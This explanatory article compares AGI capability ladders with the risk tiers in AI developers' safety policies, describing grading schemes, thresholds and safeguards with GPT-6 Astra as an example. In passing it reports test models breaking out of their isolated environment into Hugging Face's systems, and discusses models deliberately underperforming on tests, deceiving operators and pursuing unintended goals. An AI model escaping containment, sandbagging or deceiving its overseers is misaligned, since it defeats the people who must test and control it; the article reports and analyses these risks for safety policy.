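# AGI capability ladders and the risk tiers in AI developers' safety policies

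## Two kinds of scale for AI capability

AI developers grade their models on two kinds of scale. A capability ladder is a set of ordered levels that describe progress toward AI with general human-level ability and beyond. Reaching a level on a ladder doesn't oblige anyone to act. A risk tier is a level in a developer's safety policy. Once a model reaches it, the developer must have specified protections in place, such as tighter security or limits on who may use the model. The two scales are easy to confuse because both run from low to high and use short labels, but a model can rank high on one and low on the other.

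GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, has a grade on each kind of scale. Two days before the launch, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had received this grade. The grade is used to decide what protection a model needs, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the protections.

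Astra's other grade came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, at a press briefing for the launch. Brockman told reporters he personally believed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that Astra might be the model that marked its arrival, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. Such a label describes how far AI has come, but no safeguard depended on whether Brockman was right.

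### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. No more exact definition is generally accepted. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article on military technology for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. From 2001, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists as a term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. Their definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Morris and colleagues liked that this offers a possible measure, but objected that some abilities have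 no clear price and that legal or social reasons may keep a system from being used for a job it can do.

Whether AGI already exists depends on how it is defined. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the chatbots of the day already were AGI because they could handle such a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth is not enough if the answers are unreliable. They proposed a scale of levels instead of a single threshold. The rival definitions are far apart on that scale, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's fits level 1 and OpenAI's fits level 4.

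Developers today mostly grade frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They run capability evaluations, which test how well a new model performs some task. For a risk tier, the task is a dangerous one or a stand-in for it. OpenAI first tested Astra's hacking ability with a benchmark on which the model scored 100%, but worried that the test material had leaked into the training data. It then assembled 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measured how often Astra could turn them into working attacks. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system. Developers report results like these in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, a system card usually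 covers the threats the developer considered, the test results and the protections in place.

A raw test score can be a misleading measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that can explain how a disease spreads adds little if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Developers therefore try to estimate uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's ability to do something harmful compared with the tools already available. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its first safety policy in 2023, it used search engines and textbooks as the baseline. A model that could give instructions for a bioweapon belonged in a lower tier if the instructions were unreliable or could be found with a search engine, and in a higher tier if the model substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

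A model's risk tier therefore depends partly on conditions outside the model. Anthropic (2023) said that a model could later drop to a lower tier if defences against biological or cyber attack improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available anyway. The one exception is that other companies' language models do not count toward the baseline, because otherwise each developer could excuse a dangerous product by pointing to a rival's.

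Morris and colleagues' capability ladder compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Risk tiers based on uplift instead compare what a person can do with the model and without it. Some risk tiers don't use uplift. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, for example, depends on what a model can do without human help.

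Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model. Anthropic divided the dangers into those that come from using a model and those that come from merely possessing one. Developers address the first kind by filtering dangerous requests, limiting access and monitoring users. They address the second by securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. Misbehaviour by the model itself requires further safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that check the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stop anything that looks unauthorised.

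An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have protection Y in place if a model can do X. X is a capability threshold, a description of a dangerous ability that puts a model in a higher tier. A designation is the developer's formal decision that a model has reached that tier or must be treated as if it had. Anthropic explained the need for such rules to the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 by comparing AI development with carmaking. Carmakers do not have to worry that a new car will spontaneously acquire a rocket boost, but AI developers face surprises of that kind because they cannot fully predict what a larger model will be able to do.

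A conditional rule lets a company commit to addressing risks that, as Anthropic (2026) put it in a later review of its policy, are absent when the policy is written but could emerge rapidly. The rule also requires little of the company until the condition is met, which must have made it easier to adopt. Anthropic assured customers in 2023 that the policy would not disrupt the products they were already using. A capability ladder also defines conditions, in the form of capability levels, but it doesn't specify what a company must do when a system reaches them.

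### How the frameworks appeared

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, first suggested if-then policies, and its evaluations team advised Anthropic on writing one. Anthropic became the first major AI company to issue such a policy when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy introduced a numbered series of tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In November 2023, Morris and seven co-authors at Google DeepMind released the first version of *Levels of AGI*, the best-known capability ladder. The paper discusses a definition of AGI by Shane Legg, one of the co-authors. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 (Security Buzz, *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability*). OpenAI assigns its thresholds, High and Critical, separately for each category of risk it tracks.

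Google DeepMind published its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. Its thresholds are called critical capability levels (CCLs), the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-stage ladder, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

Within ten months the field had three safety policies and two ladders, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each written both a policy and a ladder less than a year apart. Morris and colleagues hoped that each level of their ladder would come with a list of the risks it introduced, and a company could have attached its safeguards to those levels. Google DeepMind instead built its safety policy around particular dangerous capabilities, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done. *Levels of AGI* is a research paper and OpenAI's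 stages became public through a news report, whereas the safety policies are public commitments by the companies.

Williams and Freund counted 11 companies that had followed Anthropic in adopting safety policies by early 2026, and they trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act partly to these frameworks. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". OpenAI did so in three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, which is longer than that phrase suggests.

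The policies have also changed considerably. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records eight revisions since the original, most recently version 3.4 in July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. In 2023, Anthropic used "ASL" for both a class of model and a standard of safeguards. From October 2024 the term meant only the safeguards, and since February 2026 Anthropic has kept it for protections around existing models and no longer uses it to plan for future ones. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was redrafting its Preparedness Framework. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that models under test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

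*Levels of AGI* has changed less than the safety policies have. Its September 2025 version kept the basic scheme and renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional". One likely reason is that an awkward threshold has no practical effect on a capability ladder but can delay a product when it is in a safety policy.

### The borrowed models

Morris and colleagues took their precedent from SAE International, an engineering body whose levels of driving automation run from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Anthropic modelled its ASLs loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the danger of the organisms it handles.

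Morris and colleagues and Anthropic each borrowed a scale that suited their purpose. A driving automation level describes what the automation does, and lawmakers decide separately what to require of a car at that level. Morris and colleagues valued this scale for making discussion of policy and progress clearer. A biosafety level, by contrast, specifies precautions. Anthropic likewise wanted "ASL-3" to refer primarily to a set of safety measures, though it accepted "ASL-3 model" as convenient shorthand for a model that needs them.

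These comparisons have limits. Driving is one activity, while a level of AGI covers most of the cognitive tasks people do. Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can place systems on their ladder unambiguously without a standard set of test tasks, which did not exist when they wrote. Scientists can study the pathogens in the highest biosafety levels, but the higher ASLs referred to systems that nobody had built. Anthropic likened the exercise to building an aeroplane while flying it. In 2023 it defined its tiers only as far as ASL-3 and promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Federal health agencies publish the American biosafety levels for laboratories to follow, but an AI developer writes its own tiers and decides which of them its model has reached.

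### The two scales side by side

A safety policy assigns particular people to place models in its tiers and sets out what the company must do next, whereas nobody has the job of placing models on a capability ladder. Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1 themselves and called their placements approximate, and Brockman graded Astra in conversation with reporters. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the process and recommends safeguards. The company may not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

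| | Capability ladder | Risk tier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To describe progress toward general human-level AI and beyond | To decide when a model needs stronger safeguards |
| Object measured | Performance compared with that of people | A specific dangerous ability, often judged by the uplift it gives |
| Breadth | Most cognitive tasks taken together | Usually one area of risk at a time, such as cybersecurity or biological weapons |
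| Who assigns the level | Anyone: researchers, executives, commentators | The developer, through a procedure in its own policy |
| What follows | Nothing by itself | Safeguards before release and, at some tiers, during development |

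## How a capability ladder assigns a level

To place a system on a capability ladder, an evaluator has to know which abilities count, whom to compare the system with, and how to combine many results into one level. In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues define the comparison with people fairly precisely but leave much of the rest open. OpenAI's five stages and *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 scoring scheme, each use a different method. The same system can count as AGI on one of these scales and fall well short on another.

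### The principles behind Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles that they think any definition should meet. Two of these determine the ladder's structure: a definition should cover both performance and generality, and it should set out several levels.

The other four principles concern what to test. Evaluators should look at what a system can do and ignore how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. The tasks should be cognitive. A robot body would make a system more general, but AGI doesn't require one. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask a person for help. A system that can do a job in a test qualifies even if nobody has deployed it to do that job. The tasks should also resemble things people value in real life, even where other tests are easier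 to score.

A system's potential performance can differ from the performance users actually get. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because it drew better than most people. They conceded that in practice it might be only "Competent", because most users could not write the prompts that got the best results.

### Two axes

The ladder is a grid with six levels of performance (depth) down the side and two categories of generality (breadth), narrow and general, across the top. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Levels 2 to 4 are defined by percentiles among adults who have the relevant skill, so a system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of them. Comparing a chess program with all adults instead would set a much lower bar, because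 most adults don't play chess.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, as rated in 2023 | General systems, as rated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
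| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is at level 5 because it does this one task better than the world's top scientists. A general system at level 5 would be artificial superintelligence. Morris and colleagues suggest that it might also do things no person can, such as communicate with animals.

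The grid has only two columns, so it has no place for a system broader than AlphaFold but much narrower than a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this objection in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI agents.

### The "most tasks" rule and the ratings

General systems perform better on some tasks than on others, so Morris and colleagues rate a system by the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks and may be far better at some of them.

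"Levels of AGI" rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and anything that depended on getting facts right. It therefore placed them at level 1 overall, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that the paper considers the best fit for many earlier conceptions of AGI.

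Those ratings are now more than three years old. The September 2025 revision of the paper repeats them, and Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes this as a 2025 judgement that models had still reached only Emerging AGI. But the revised text still dates the ratings to September 2023, so they don't cover later models.

The nearest thing to a new rating is in a paper on jaggedness, the tendency of AI models to be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measured how far a model's score lies from the human average:

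z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of the human scores. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 on a 2025 mathematics contest where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. Its z was therefore 1.99, roughly the top 3% of contestants. On a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z of −1.02, or roughly the bottom 16%. By the ladder's percentiles, the model is Expert in mathematics and below Competent in visual reasoning on these tests. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the human average on both tests, with z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47 respectively.

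Two tests can't support an overall level, and Morris and colleagues didn't assign one to either model. They used the numbers only to illustrate the method. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a fuller way for Google DeepMind to test general ability, but it grades only hypothetical systems. The September 2023 ratings therefore appear to be Morris and colleagues' latest.

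Shane Legg, who worked on both *Levels of AGI* and the March 2026 framework, has also used a simpler scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg put the chance of reaching it by 2028 at 50%, which implies that Legg thought no system had reached it yet.

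### What the rule leaves open

Given a fixed list of tasks, a system's level would be the highest one it reaches on at least a share p of them. Morris and colleagues specify neither the list nor p, and they leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory.

Their remarks about p don't quite agree. They first write that a system can be assumed to have a level once it passes "the majority" of a future benchmark at that level. A few lines later, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. In the 2026 jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues describe a system's AGI level as the floor of its general ability, with spikes above it. If "floor" is taken literally to mean the lowest score, a single bad weakness would set the level.

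Morris and colleagues wanted the missing benchmark to be "living", with testers continuing to add tasks, because no fixed list could cover everything a general system might do. They were also unsure whether the people an AI system is compared with should have tools. For a self-driving car, they thought a driver with modern safety aids might be a fairer comparison than one without.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole AI system, including its built-in tools, and accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, the software that surrounds it. The effect can be large. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments.

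### Risk at each level

Morris and colleagues describe risks at their levels but don't specify safeguards, although Google DeepMind has since written a safety plan around the Exceptional level. Below Expert AGI, they expect harm to come mostly from what people do with a system, by accident or on purpose. At Expert AGI, they expect economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace workers in more industries, but also fewer of the simple mistakes weaker systems make. They associate most concerns about existential risk with Exceptional AGI and superintelligence. For instance, a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

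Morris and colleagues also consider the order in which a system gains abilities and how much freedom people give it. A system that became strong in chemical engineering before it became strong in ethical reasoning might be dangerous because of that order. To account for freedom, they add a separate scale of autonomy from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is a fully autonomous agent. At the levels in between, the AI acts as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, in that order. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to grant. The risks vary with that choice. People may trust an AI consultant too readily, while a fully autonomous agent may pursue the wrong goals.

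Anthropic published its first safety policy while "Levels of AGI" was being written, and the paper suggests connecting the two scales. An AGI benchmark could include test items matched to the dangerous abilities in Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, so that a position on the ladder would point to particular risks and precautions. The paper leans toward including such items as long as testers run them in isolation, but notes that malicious developers could use a public test of dangerous skills as a training target.

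### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's ladder names kinds of system and has no percentiles. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the definitions from the internal document that Bloomberg reproduced. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Chatbots can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners can solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents can take actions.
4. Innovators can help people invent things.
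5. Organizations can do the work of a whole organisation.

According to PYMNTS's summary of Bloomberg's report, a Reasoner solves problems as well as a person with a doctorate, and an Agent can act for a user over several days. In July 2024, OpenAI believed it was at level 1 and approaching level 2.

These labels are easier to grasp than a percentile on an unspecified list of tasks, but less precise. The definitions don't specify how often an Agent may fail or how important an Innovator's inventions must be. None of the five is labelled AGI, and Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale. Bloomberg had described the stages as benchmarks for "human-level AI", but *Misnaming and other issues*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the upper ones describe superintelligence. The objection seems fair for level 5 at least,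 since no single person can do the work of an organisation.

The numbering also implies an order that AI development may not follow. For example, a system could help with an invention before it can be left to work alone for several days.

### A Definition of AGI

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, specify much of what *Levels of AGI* leaves open. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. For the list of abilities they used Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. The scheme has ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points:

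AGI score = s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀, where each s lies between 0% and 10%

A score of 100% means AGI. Each broad ability is worth at most 10 points, which are divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories and events, and 3 for exact recall. A system that already has full marks in mathematics gains nothing from being superhuman at it.

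Hendrycks and colleagues reported scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
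| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The zeros for memory storage mean neither model could keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Developers partly work around this by having a model reread very long texts, such as an entire codebase, each time it needs them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation and fails when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience.

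A total can hide this kind of weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no long-term memory storage could score 90% and still be badly impaired, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the scores at all, because a sum treats the abilities as interchangeable. Replacing the sum with a geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero.

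The scheme describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, so two graders can score the same model differently. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also leaves unclear whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the scheme still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-5, so GPT-5's 57%, from 2025, is a poor guide to where AI stands now.

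The score also does not work as a safety trigger. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from "Cyberwarfare AI" and "Pandemic AI" (AI that can create pathogens able to cause a pandemic). They note that these kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

### Google DeepMind's ability profiles

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 also divides general intelligence into ten parts, but it gives no total score. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several faculties at once. Evaluators give the system and a group of people the same private test tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions. They then plot the percentage of people that the system outperforms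 in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, a group that is easier to beat than the adults with the relevant skill used in *Levels of AGI*. But *Levels of AGI* requires strength only in most areas, while Burnell and colleagues regard a score below the human median in even one faculty as a significant weakness. They credit a system with matching at least half of the sample only if it reaches the median in all ten faculties.

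The framework couldn't be applied straight away because there were no good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build them.

### One system, three grades

An invented example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose that evaluators give a system ten equally important tasks, one for each ability in *A Definition of AGI*, and get these results:

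| Ability | Percentile among skilled adults | Points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 99th | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 95th | 10 |
| Mathematics | 99th | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 92nd | 9 |
| Working memory | 90th | 8 |
| Long-term memory storage | Level of an unskilled person | 1 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 60th | 6 |
| Visual processing | 55th | 5 |
| Auditory processing | 70th | 7 |
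| Speed | 95th | 8 |

*Levels of AGI* bases a system's level on its performance on "most" tasks, so the evaluators count the tasks at each level. The system reaches the 90th percentile on six of the ten tasks and the 50th on nine. If "most" means more than half, it is an Expert AGI, level 3. If "most" means 90%, it is a Competent AGI, level 2. If the weakest task sets the level, it is an Emerging AGI, the level ChatGPT received in 2023.

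*A Definition of AGI* adds up the points and gives the system 74%, so it is not AGI by that paper's definition. Yet under the 90% rule, the system has just reached the level that Morris and colleagues matched to many conceptions of AGI.

OpenAI's stages depend on what the system does, so they require different information. Suppose a system solves problems as well as someone with a doctorate and has helped engineers invent a better battery, but loses track of any job that lasts more than an afternoon. If a system has to pass the stages in order, it is a Reasoner (level 2), although it also fits the description of an Innovator (level 4).

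Now suppose that its developers improve its long-term memory storage to the 60th percentile, a score worth 6 points, and that it can then work alone for several days. Its total rises only from 74% to 79%. Its grade on *Levels of AGI* stays the same if "most" means more than half or 90%, but rises from Emerging to Competent if the weakest task determines the grade. If OpenAI's levels must be reached in order, the system rises from level 2 to level 4.

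## How a risk tier triggers safeguards

The developer first describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, works out which ability the model would need, and tests for that ability. It then decides whether the model has reached the risk tier, allowing for what the tests may have missed. The tier determines which safeguards the model needs, and a complete policy also covers what happens if those safeguards aren't ready.

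The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are most alike in the early steps. They differ more on what a company must do when its safeguards fall short, and Anthropic dropped its strict rule on this in February 2026.

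### From threat model to threshold

A threat model describes who could use an AI model to cause harm, by what steps and on what scale. The AI model itself can also cause harm if it acts on a goal its developer did not intend. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides an attacker's work into five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and tests how much an AI model could help at each stage.

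OpenAI makes a danger a "tracked category", with its own thresholds, only if the danger has a plausible route to severe harm and OpenAI can measure the relevant ability. The harm must also have been out of reach with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

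OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 because it did not fit these criteria. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a "research category", which has no High or Critical threshold, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting. Even a danger that could kill many people may therefore lack a risk tier because it is hard to measure.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains most directly how to derive a capability threshold from a threat model. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each critical capability level (CCL) as the minimum set of abilities a model needs to follow one of them. It considers the risk from a model below every threshold acceptable, because the model should lack the abilities those paths require.

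This reasoning fails if the staff overlook a path. Anthropic tried to guard against that in version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, by asking for a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk.

### Testing and the margin for error

A determined attacker may get much more out of a model than an ordinary user does. To find out how much, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available. Every covered model first goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The company's Safety Advisory Group can then order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

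Low scores on capability tests are easier to interpret than high ones. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a pathogen is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, but one that answers them all may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

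Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a CCL. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and reassesses a later version only if that version has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier judgement. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds, meant to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next full assessment.

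When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how near the critical capability level (CCL) is and staff draw up a response plan. If they judge that the CCL is still distant and the risk acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. That makes sense if the original threshold was too sensitive, but it also lets the company loosen the threshold after a model has reached it.

Anthropic's first policy set the margin at a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at 60 units. The tests should then trigger a warning at 10. If Anthropic tests a model just below 10 and retests it after a fourfold increase, the second test comes just below 40, which is still below 60.

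In version 2, Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure because it did not think the science of testing was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. Staff made informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next round of tests. They retested after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements to the way people train and use a finished model. The limit had been three months, but Anthropic found that this left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

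OpenAI has no fixed margin either. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use the model. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI suggests in its framework assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's real ability.

### Who makes the designation

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the test results. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The group also considers how reliable the tests were, so it does not decide on scores alone. Company leaders then approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

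Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. The same two people approve Anthropic's risk assessments today. Google DeepMind's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the framework's new governance section thin and objects that Google DeepMind still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

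These decision-makers often have to act without a clear answer. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's staff had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, or the company would treat the model as having crossed it. This is a precautionary designation, which places a model in a higher tier because tests could not rule out the dangerous ability. Anthropic warned that this uncertainty could last a long time.

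OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whether in training, testing or other work. OpenAI made the formal designation on September 1, after further tests.

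### What "ASL" has meant

Anthropic has substantially changed the structure of its risk tiers while keeping the same label, AI Safety Level (ASL). In version 1 of its policy, an ASL covered both models and safeguards, which tied protections to broad categories of model even though the danger might come from one particular ability.

Under version 1 of Anthropic's policy, autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, was enough to trigger stricter standards. Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections. Version 2, in October 2024, made it a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

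Version 2 also separated the trigger from the response. A capability threshold now determined when Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and an ASL named the standard it had to meet. Each ASL had two parts, one for deployment and one for security:

| | ASL-2 | ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Usage rules, training against harmful answers, automated detection and rewards for people who report flaws | Several layers of defence that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, with quick repairs when one fails |
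| Security | Protection against most opportunistic attackers | Protection against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle model weights |

A threshold could require one part of ASL-3 without the other, so "ASL-3 model" was no longer an exact description. Under version 2.2, a model that could help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed both parts. A model that could do the job of an entry-level AI researcher needed only the security part and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals.

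Anthropic changed the standards as it approached them. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, arguing that thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude employees with access to the systems that handle model weights. It first applied ASL-3 to a model that same month.

Anthropic justified the second change by arguing that the biological threat behind ASL-3 involves many people having access to an unguarded model. It argued that a trick that defeats the filters for everyone is more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees able to carry it out. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic changed the standard just before it had to meet it, so outsiders can't be sure whether the argument or the deadline prompted the change.

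Version 3, in February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections in place for existing models. For future models, Anthropic stopped listing controls in advance because it had found such lists too rigid. It now describes the kind of argument for safety that a developer should be able to make. Version 3 also divides the response to each threshold into what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds:

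| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Apply at least ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
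| AI in high-stakes settings that might pursue the wrong goals | Publish its models' abilities and tendencies, and how it monitors them | A strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, full records of AI development and at least one outside review | Protection against leading states and against the developer's own staff |

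A model meets the first threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls for trusted users exempt from these classifiers, and continual testing that tries to break the defences. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry at this threshold.

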